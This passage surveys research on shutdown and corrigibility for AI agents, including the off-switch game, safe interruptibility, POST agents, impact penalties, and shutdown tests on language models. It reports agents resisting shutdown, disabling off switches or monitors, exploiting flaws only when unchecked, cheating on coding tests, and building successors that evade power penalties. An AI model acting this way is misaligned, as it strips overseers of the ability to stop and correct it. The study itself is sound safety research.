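A program that stops producing percepts may just be a poor model of a world that continues. Such programs can make the agent's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that this shortfall tends to match the agent's chance of dying. They propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next.

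The agent then works with a set of probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability differently over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with a *Choquet integral*, which here gives the expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

If the possible rewards include 0 and are never negative, this changes nothing, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, under these conditions, the standard value is a special case of theirs.

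The agent's choice can depend on whether the shortfall is read as death or as ignorance. One example is a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The risky action pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends instead. The first reward counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. If the shortfall means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1, so the agent plays safe. Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which still pays 1 per step because no reward in this environment is lower. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

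The ignorance reading also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. After we subtract 2 in the depot, the lowest reward is −2, so the worst continuation is worth −20. The agent avoids shutdown, as it did when off was a state with its own reward. The worst case shifts with the rewards, so the shutdown incentive is 10 both before and after the change.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. An agent that assumed the best continuation would value shutdown at 10 in the original depot, the same as staying on, and would have no incentive to avoid it. An agent could also ignore the programs that have stopped predicting and scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, but it would then never expect the interaction to end.

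They also extend AIXI to goals other than total reward by letting designers assign a utility to any history of actions and percepts, including one that ends. Under the death reading, designers could choose the value of being off instead of accepting 0. For example, designers could assign 8 to a history in which the sorting agent launched its program before the press. But the history stops at the press, so this utility can't depend on whether the program is running afterwards.

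### Off as a fixed payoff

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also gives off a value of 0, but this is the value to the person, whose preferences the robot is trying to satisfy. If U is what the proposed action is worth to the person, the payoffs are:

| Robot's choice | Person allows the action | Person switches the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
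| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Assigning a value of zero to being off is harmless here because U then measures how much better or worse the action is than being off. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting for the person to decide therefore gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones, so it is never worse than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

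In the earlier hotel example, where the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, asking her is worth 18 and booking outright is worth 10. The difference of 8 is the average loss that Alice prevents by saying no to bad bookings.

Rob gains by waiting only because Alice's answer depends on what the booking is worth. Suppose lightning would switch Rob off 40% of the time while he waited, regardless of the booking's value, and Alice never intervened. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Rob would do better to book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that a robot which treats the person as a random part of its environment never gains by waiting.

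The result also depends on what happens to the person when the robot is off. If a travel agent would then find Alice a room worth 20 to her, she should approve only bookings worth more than 20. Asking is then worth 28, compared with 20 for switching off and 10 for booking outright. But if being off would leave her stranded, at a value of −50, she would approve every booking, so asking would be no better than booking outright. In that case, the robot gains nothing by consulting her because she can't do without it. Carey and Everitt's condition of caution addresses this problem.

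### How reliable must the person be?

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who allows an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means less reliable decisions. This person rarely makes costly mistakes but often gets minor decisions wrong.

Suppose β is 10 and the robot is certain that the action is worth 10. The person allows it 73% of the time, so waiting is worth 7.3 and the robot acts at once. Now suppose the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with a mean of 10. If the standard deviation is 10, acting still beats waiting by about 1.3. If it is 20, waiting is better by about 2.1, because the person prevents enough large losses to make up for their mistakes.

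For bell-curve estimates in general, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the robot's estimate. The slope is how quickly the probability of approval rises with U, so it measures how closely the person's decisions follow their interests. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The last term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U.

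Deferring isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is in no position to correct it, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

Making a robot extremely uncertain about what people want might make it always defer to them, but a robot that knows too little can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

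The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide whether to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this assumption as an important limitation.

### When the AI and the person know different things

Garber and colleagues drop the original game's assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In their earlier file-deletion example, only the user knows the system and only the AI knows the code. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The payoffs show why the AI shouldn't always wait for permission, even from a perfectly rational user.

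| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, a user with the old system should refuse, because the average payoff from running the code is −1, and a user with the new system should agree, because the average is 2. The code then runs in two of the four cases, so the overall average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running old code immediately, for an average payoff of 1, and waiting only when the code is new. A user who sees the AI wait can then infer that the code is new, which would be impossible if the AI always waited. The user therefore correctly refuses on the old system and agrees on the new one, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

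The AI can always wait without losing anything if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, telling the person more can make the AI defer less.

In one such case, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
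|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI always to wait and for the user to agree only on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the user sees the whole number, the best plan gives an average payoff of 4/3. The AI then runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B, which the user refuses on 1.0. With the extra information, the AI and the user can avoid the crash worth −5 and run the code in every other case, but only if the AI stops asking about type A.

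Letting the AI send messages doesn't necessarily help either. If it can pass on everything it knows, it can always wait. But if it has only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn an AI that always waits into one that almost never does. So a designer can't rely on giving people somewhat more information to keep an AI easy to switch off.

These examples assume that the two players coordinate perfectly, but the problem remains when the person ignores what the AI reveals by waiting. In that case, giving the person more information can even lower the payoff the two share. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise. They also note that a payoff function may not capture everything people want, so a plan that maximizes it is not necessarily best for the user.

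### Overriding the agent's actions

An agent that keeps learning while it operates may be stopped many times, and each stop can affect what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which earns more reward. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operators have to shut down the robot and bring it inside. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward, and so stay indoors even when the weather is fine.

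"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a change to the agent rather than to its surroundings. When the operators interrupt, a different policy temporarily chooses the agent's actions, for example one that makes it stand still. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to act as would be best if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

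This differs from earning as much as possible given the interruptions, as one of their examples shows. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one room, or 1 per step by following a route through a second room. With a discount of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and the route is worth 2. If the operators interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second room, and it loses that step's reward each time, the route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore never enters the second room, but a safely interruptible agent still learns to take the route.

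This approach depends on how the agent learns from experience, unlike the indifference methods, which change its rewards or objective. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each state. After every step, both move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. For that next value, Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whereas Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes.

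Suppose the sorting agent earns 1 for a step into the loading bay, where the best action is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing still there for one step is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the agent earns nothing on that step and can take the best action on the next. If the operators make it stand still, Q-learning moves its estimate for entering the bay towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. The interruption therefore lowers Sarsa's estimate for entering the bay but not Q-learning's.

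Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa with a simple variant, *Safe Sarsa*, which after an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operators imposed.

Their proofs require the agent to keep exploring, which constant interruptions could prevent. The agent therefore has to ignore some interruptions, though fewer and fewer over time. They prove that even an uncomputable agent, which learns to do well in every deterministic computable environment, can be safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. In that proof, a press takes effect at step t with a probability of at most

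1 − 1/log(t + 1).

With natural logarithms, the agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps, which would be alarming in a real stop button. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability of obeying a press can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

They also assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward for its task. They don't cover interruptions the agent knows about in advance, such as an hour's maintenance every night. The agent should prepare for these, which it can't do if it acts as though it will never be interrupted.

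*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the means of doing so. It recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to terminating it. An override that replaces the agent's next action can pause, redirect or stop it, but reversal also requires someone to undo what the agent has already done. The document assigns this job to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs.

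### Which algorithms learn to avoid overrides?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the idea to any process that changes an agent's actions. They add to a Markov decision process the probability that each action is carried out, given the state and the agent's whole policy. This can represent a supervisor, a faulty motor, or a person who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) identifies this model as the closest formal description of the temporary drone overrides it considers.

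Some overrides leave the agent with influence, unlike the earlier controller that replaces every command with "hold still". If a supervisor steps in only after seeing something suspicious in the policy, the agent can still affect what happens by changing its policy.

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies. Virtual Sarsa uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually carried out, after any override. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and move towards those that earn the most total reward.

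In their own test environment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the other one instead. Both tasks have a flaw that the agent can exploit. Doing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which gives a reward of −3.

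The other two environments are small grids in which the agent walks to a goal. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on the way unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

| Algorithm | Behaviour in the simulation test | Average reward in that test | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
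|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real task, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulated task and exploits the flaw there | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The averages follow from the payoffs and the 10% of cases in which the agent gets the other task. An agent that chose the real task and always did the work properly would earn 1.8. In the simulation test, each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. The grid results were less stable, because some runs of Virtual Sarsa kept switching between disabling the off switch and leaving it alone.

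Langlois and Everitt explain the pattern by what each algorithm optimises. They prove that when Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge, the result is the best policy for a world without overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for an override of its current action. It therefore avoids the real task, where the supervisor would step in, but if it ends up there anyway, it still tries to exploit the flaw. Evolution strategies select whichever policy earns the most reward, even one that looks good only when the supervisor checks it.

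The best-performing algorithm is therefore the most worrying. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they exploit the flaw openly, which lets the supervisor see that the reward needs fixing. Their result is also evidence against assuming that every reinforcement learning agent will resist interruption, since some common algorithms don't learn to maximize reward when something changes their actions.

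But an agent that ignores overrides also ignores other changes to its actions, including those it causes by damaging itself. That is why Q-learning leaves the off switch alone but drinks the whisky. Designers can sometimes get it to leave both alone by choosing which action the algorithm records. If it records the action the agent chose, and not the random one that followed, the whisky's effects become part of how the world responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This works only when the change depends on the action the agent chose in its current state, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

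## Building the definition into the agent's goals, and the problem of successors

Operators can use a definition of "disabled" to check an agent from outside, and designers can build one into the agent's goals, for example by rewarding the agent for being disabled or penalizing it for having too much influence. The agent then looks for the easiest way to meet the definition as written. If the definition covers only the agent's own later actions, SUCCESSOR meets it even though the agent's program keeps sorting parcels.

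### Shutdown as the agent's only goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work out of such an agent, its designers restrict its access to the off switch. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe once the agent has finished enough tasks. If the agent learns to crack the safe's codes before then, it will turn itself off. The goal therefore works as a trip wire that shuts the agent down when it acquires a dangerous ability.

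Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is much easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. They suggest counting an agent as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a threshold.

This definition doesn't cover other machines. Suppose the operators will open the safe after 1,000 parcels, which would take the sorting agent 1,000 steps alone. If the agent first starts a program on a second belt, together they sort 1.8 parcels per step and finish in about 556 steps. The agent then presses the button, its computing drops to zero, and it has fully achieved its goal. The program keeps running, because stopping it would only have delayed the agent's own shutdown.

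In a footnote, Goldstein and Robinson say they expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build safe helpers because it shares human developers' worry that a new system might learn the wrong goal. This worry gives the agent a good reason to avoid helpers that could interfere with its shutdown. But the sorting program can't interfere, so the agent has no reason to care what the program does afterwards.

Widening the definition to cover copies creates the opposite problem. Another footnote describes an agent that considers itself identical to all its copies and similar versions. It might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they are all off.

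The definition of "disabled" based on comparing policies also works badly as a goal, because the agent could meet it by burning down the depot. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* suggests counting only states where the agent has shut down harmlessly. That rules out the fire, but someone then has to specify what counts as harmless, and the goal is no longer simple.

The designers must also say how long the shutdown has to last. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences, so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is "asleep". These defences would be a successor, because they would keep acting while the agent is off.

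Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because such an agent may manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can learn from each failure, since an agent that misbehaves to be turned off does end up off. They also suggest a slow shutdown, which would leave a misbehaving agent running but with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. Misbehaving would then be a worse route to shutdown than doing the work. This reply is convincing when the misbehaviour is mild, as in their example of an agent that produces disturbing pictures instead of cute animals. It is much weaker if the quickest way to alarm the operators is to hurt someone.

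Goldstein and Robinson accept that safety measures can make an agent less useful, a loss known as a *safety tax*. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax.

### Preferences only between lives of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that work towards ordinary goals but don't care when they shut down. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A *trajectory* is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

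An agent here prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Under Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers staying on to being off, or the reverse, has a reason to influence the button. The lack of preference must therefore persist under any improvement to either option, or a slight improvement to one option could create such a preference.

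In one of Thornley's examples, the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it can either allow or resist shutdown. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to keep running for longer.

| | One-step life | Two-step life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

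An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) compares its options separately for each trajectory length, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip than resisting at both lengths.

The argument also needs the agent not to give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. Thornley gives the example of a free ice cream whose flavour is chosen by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. An agent that satisfies both conditions is *neutral*, which means it never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. With some further conditions, it adds up the utility it would get at each length and ignores how likely each length is.

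Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so that a neutral robot will still look before crossing the road. If a car destroys the robot at the first timestep and the signal comes at the fifth, that life counts as being as long as one in which the robot works until the fifth timestep, so the robot can prefer not to be hit.

But the agent's life is recorded as ending at the signal even if a successor is still running. Suppose the signal reaches the sorting agent after either two or four steps, and parcels keep arriving until the tenth step. The agent can sort one parcel per step from the start, or it can spend the first step writing a program that takes over the belt after the signal and sorts 0.8 parcels per step.

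| | Signal after two steps | Signal after four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels before the signal, without the program | 2 | 4 |
| Parcels before the signal, with the program | 1 | 3 |
| All parcels, without the program | 2 | 4 |
| All parcels, with the program | 7.4 | 7.8 |

The agent writes the program if it values every parcel that results from its actions, but not if it values only parcels sorted before the signal. Thornley's paperclip agent has the first kind of goal, since it prefers whichever life *results in* more paperclips. Both versions of the sorting agent satisfy POST and leave the button alone, but the one that writes the program leaves the depot in SUCCESSOR.

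Now suppose the designers count the agent's life as over only when the program has stopped too. In a life of two, four or ten steps, the agent can sort 2, 4 or 10 parcels if it doesn't write the program, but at most 1, 3 or 9 if it does. A neutral agent then doesn't write the program, provided it gives every length some probability whether or not it writes the program, as Thornley expects of any competent agent. The agent's goal and the program are the same as before, so its choice changes only because the definition of shutdown did.

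Thornley answers the worry about new agents differently. The easiest new agents for a neutral agent to make are perfect copies of itself, which are also neutral. To produce a capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, which would be hard to do reliably and easier for people to notice. This answer works best for successors as sophisticated as the original, and less well for the sorting program, which isn't a copy and needs no training.

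A neutral agent may also build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. In Thornley's example, the agent earns its user $1 in each of its first two steps, and a coin toss determines whether a third step would earn $0 or $3. If the third step would earn $3, the agent will probably be shut down before reaching it, unless it has already built the robot. The robot raises the chance of a three-step life that earns the $3 from 10% to 40%, while the chance of a three-step life that earns $0 in the third step stays at 50%. Average earnings across three-step lives therefore rise from $2.50 to $3.33, and two-step lives earn $2 either way.

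The agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. If the agent weighs both lengths equally, it will build the robot at any price below about 42 cents. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive in practice. A neutral agent also won't pay extra to hide them, so people would often notice in time.

### A tiny chance of surviving the command

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that this approach treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. In one of Thornley's own examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still on afterwards. It has a 99% chance of staying on if it works legally, but only 1% if it steals. On average, working legally earns $100 and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent ignores these odds and steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether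 or not it is shut down. Thornley accepts that such agents are reckless, but points out that people can shut them down and retrain them.

The same thing can happen after a shutdown command. Suppose the sorting agent has one step left and a one-in-a-million chance of continuing past it. It can sort one more parcel, or start a job that delivers five parcels if the agent survives and none otherwise. Sorting gives 1 parcel at either length, for a sum of 2. The job gives 0 parcels at the shorter length and 5 at the longer, for a sum of 5, so the agent starts the job.

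Thornley's paper gives a partial answer. Designers can train the agent to value an extra dollar in lives of one length as much as 50 cents in lives of another, so that it acts as though the first length were half as likely. If they gave survival a weight of one in a million, the sorting agent would sort the parcel. But each weight applies to a length of life, and a command can come at any step. The agent is likely to reach a fifth step if nobody has pressed the button and very unlikely to if somebody has, so no single weight suits both cases.

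Another way to avoid the problem is to define shutdown as the receipt of the signal, so that continuing to run afterward doesn't count as a longer life. But then POST doesn't affect what the agent does after the signal arrives, and something else has to make it stop.

### Hudson's transformation

Hudson starts with almost any goal and changes what the agent gets rewarded for. The method treats shutdown as one kind of update to the agent's goal and has three steps:

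1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests.
2. For each action, predict how well the agent would do by its original goal if it took that action and refused updates.
3. Reward the agent with that prediction, plus a small bonus if it accepts updates.

The agent considers only the reward for its present choice and receives that reward before the action takes effect, so it gains nothing by staying on.

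Suppose the operators will press the sorting agent's button after the current step, and a press leads to FROZEN. The agent can use this step to sort a parcel or to cover the button. The bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Sort and accept | 1 | 10.1 |
| Cover the button and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Cover the button and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

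The transformed agent sorts the parcel and accepts the shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. The method requires that interfering with requests have at least some downside for the agent, because the prediction gives it no reason to avoid interference that has none.

Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% under the transformed one. They still cheated about 92% of the time, which is consistent with a method that makes an agent accept correction but doesn't improve its original goal.

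The transformation gives the agent no reason to write a program that works only after a shutdown, because the prediction assumes the agent will refuse to shut down. But if a helper that works alongside the agent, and that nobody can switch off, raises the value of staying on from 10 to 11, the transformed agent will launch it, as the agent with utility indifference did.

Hudson therefore adds a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating incorrigible agents. This assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to future work and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. It would not include writing an ordinary sorting program.

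### Penalties for losing options or gaining power

Designers can also leave the agent's goal alone and subtract a penalty for side effects. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. The reachability of state t from state s is

R(s; t) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

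where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to t, and γ is a discount. With a discount of 0.9, a state one step away scores 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty compares the present state with a *baseline*, the state the world would otherwise be in, and averages the losses over all states t:

penalty = average of max(0, R(baseline; t) − R(present; t)).

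If the sorting agent smashes its lamp, every state with a lit lamp becomes unreachable, so the penalty rises. States that become easier to reach don't affect the penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation*, developed by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, uses a set of extra goals that the agent isn't trying to achieve. It compares how well the agent could pursue each of them after an action with how well it could after doing nothing:

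penalty = λ × average of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then pursuing the extra goal as well as possible, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses the absolute value of each difference, so the agent is penalized for gaining power as well as for losing it. If the extra goal is to stay switched on, for example, the penalty discourages the agent from blocking its own shutdown.

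Designers can define the baseline by imagining that the agent has done nothing since the beginning, or that it does nothing only at the present step (the *stepwise* baseline).

### Armstrong's successor argument

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could avoid such penalties. In his grid world, the agent wants a robot to reach a blue button. The penalty depends on the agent's power, measured by how easily it could reach a red button. The agent starts eight squares from the red button, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its measured power is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

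The short route to the blue button passes next to the red one, where the agent's power would be 0.9. If the penalty covers any rise above the starting level and is heavy enough, the agent takes a long detour. But it can also do the following:

1. It builds a second robot from parts lying nearby, without its legs.
2. It programs the robot to stand still as long as the original agent is heading for the red button, and otherwise to go to the blue button by the short route. It makes the program hard to change.
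3. It attaches the legs and switches the robot on.
4. To measure the agent's power, the penalty assumes that the agent now heads for the red button. Under that assumption the new robot stands still, so the agent still needs eight steps. Its measured power is still 0.43, and the penalty is zero.
5. In reality the agent stays where it is, so the new robot takes the short route.

This works only if the agent gives up control of the robot. If the agent could shout "go south" and have the robot obey, it could get the red button pressed in one step, and its measured power would rise.

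The robot still can't press the red button itself. If it were going to, the agent could achieve the extra goal just by waiting, so the measure would rise as the robot approached the button. Armstrong describes the result as a weaker rule, under which the successor only has to avoid doing what the original agent must not have the power to do.

The stepwise baseline removes even this restriction. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so an agent that does nothing has a penalty of zero. The agent only has to build the robot without raising its own measured power, which it can do by programming the robot to stand still for two steps. After that, the agent does nothing forever and incurs no penalty, whatever the robot does.

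Even without a successor, the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what it could do in the future. For example, if the agent can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can take the short route itself, because it could not turn aside to the red button at any point on the way.

### Too much power or too little

If the baseline is that the agent has done nothing since the start, the trick works only against penalties for having too much power. Suppose instead that the agent is penalized for having too little power, and that it can give the robot legs only by giving up its own. It could then no longer reach the red button itself, so it would incur the penalty unless the robot still followed its orders and so extended its power.

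The difference arises because the agent and its successor can together do anything the agent can do alone. A rule that keeps the agent's power above some level therefore keeps their combined power above that level, but a rule that keeps the agent's power below some level does not limit their combined power.

Relative reachability still works with this baseline because it penalizes only lost options, but it fails with the stepwise baseline named in the 2018 paper's title. Attainable utility preservation penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, and successors mostly undermine the penalty on gains, which is the part that limits power.

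This is a problem for definitions of "disabled", because they all set an upper limit on what the agent can affect. For example, an agent rewarded for having zero empowerment could launch its program, cut its own connection to the belt and get a perfect score.

### Turner's reply

Turner responded in 2020 by proposing a penalty based on how well the agent could achieve its own goal, rather than the extra goals. Armstrong's agent avoids the original penalty because its successor can hold it back from the red button while working towards the blue one. Under Turner's version, restraining the agent to lower the penalty also makes it less able to achieve its own goal, and a successor that brings in more reward raises the penalty.

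Turner's revised penalty applies only to increases in the agent's prospects, ignores reward earned at the current step, and compares those prospects with what they would be after one step of doing nothing. In a small grid world, the agent disabled its off switch when the penalty weight λ was 1 or less under the original penalty, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the revised one.

The reply stops the agent from exploiting a gap between its own goal and the extra ones, but it keeps the stepwise baseline. Armstrong pointed out that once a successor exists, the agent can still do nothing forever and incur no penalty. It can also avoid the penalty while building the successor. Suppose the successor takes N steps to build, and the agent programs it to wait one step before starting work if it is finished on time. If the agent pauses for a step during construction, the successor is finished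 one step late and starts at once. Either way it starts after N + 1 steps, so building and pausing lead to the same future reward and the agent incurs no penalty.

Turner listed this as a remaining problem and basically agreed with Armstrong that it comes from the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions. Turner still expected a better design to solve it, but conceded that it seemed harder than the other problems because it had remained through all the other improvements.

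### What the repairs cost

The most direct repair is to measure the combined power of the agent and its successors, but designers then need to define a successor. Armstrong imagines replacing the robot with a boulder that rolls past the red button. To measure the boulder's power, we would have to ask what would happen if it decided to turn south, which makes no sense. Yet a robot with a fixed program can't turn south either, so it is hard to say why such a robot counts as a successor and the boulder doesn't.

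*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids the question by giving the agent a "spawn" action and requiring everything it spawns to inherit its values. This covers only the successors that the agent creates through that action. The model also allows ordinary commands such as "write", which might let the agent write a sorting program without using "spawn".

Inspecting every program isn't a complete solution. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program will ever finish, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but it would miss a program that first violates corrigibility after those steps.

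Another fix is to measure influence from an earlier decision rather than the button press. In SUCCESSOR, the agent's policies after the press all lead to the same result. But if we compare policies from before the launch, one leads to 0.8 parcels per step after the press and another leads to none, so the agent does not count as disabled. This works for both a boulder and a program, without anyone having to decide which is a successor.

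The drawback is that everything else the agent did before the button was pressed also counts, including the wall it built last week. An agent rewarded for having zero total influence would have a reason to undo its useful work before shutting down, for instance by taking sorted parcels back out of the bins. Operators could count only things still changing after the button is pressed, which would exclude the wall. But crops the agent had planted would still count, although few people would call a farming robot active because its wheat was growing.

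Designers can also require the agent to preserve people's access to the switch. Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals and weights them so that the agent's ordinary task never outweighs the other four. One of the four penalizes any change in the probability that the off switch will work. This protects the operators' power to stop the agent without requiring a list of all the ways to break a switch.

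Nayebi's most heavily weighted goal rewards the agent for waiting for approval, so someone has to approve every action in the basic version. The penalty for changing the switch also uses the stepwise baseline, so an agent incurs no penalty if it does nothing while a program it created earlier disables the switch. Nayebi relies on inherited values to prevent this.

The switch also has to stop the right things. In Nayebi's one-step model, the agent counts as off when its status is "off", while the rest of the world carries on. If the sorting program is part of the rest of the world, the switch in SUCCESSOR works exactly as defined even though the program keeps running. Operators could instead wire the switch to every machine the agent has been able to write to. This would stop the program without anyone having to classify it, but it would also stop whatever else those machines were doing.

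## What shutdown tests on current AI systems measure

Most shutdown tests on language models record what a model does just after someone tells it to stop. They show whether it obeys, but reveal much less about whether obeying leaves it disabled or why some models continue working.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

The best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes in detail, is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2026). They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

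An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and adding that it took priority over all other instructions reduced the rate to 2%.

Thorstad finds the original rates unsurprising because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. In the depot's terms, the script leads to FROZEN. Shutdown leaves the remaining problems unsolved, so a model that cares only about solving them gains by staying on.

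In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind made the instructions even clearer by telling three models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to run the command. According to Thorstad, this removed all resistance, even when the models had information that a more capable system would replace them.

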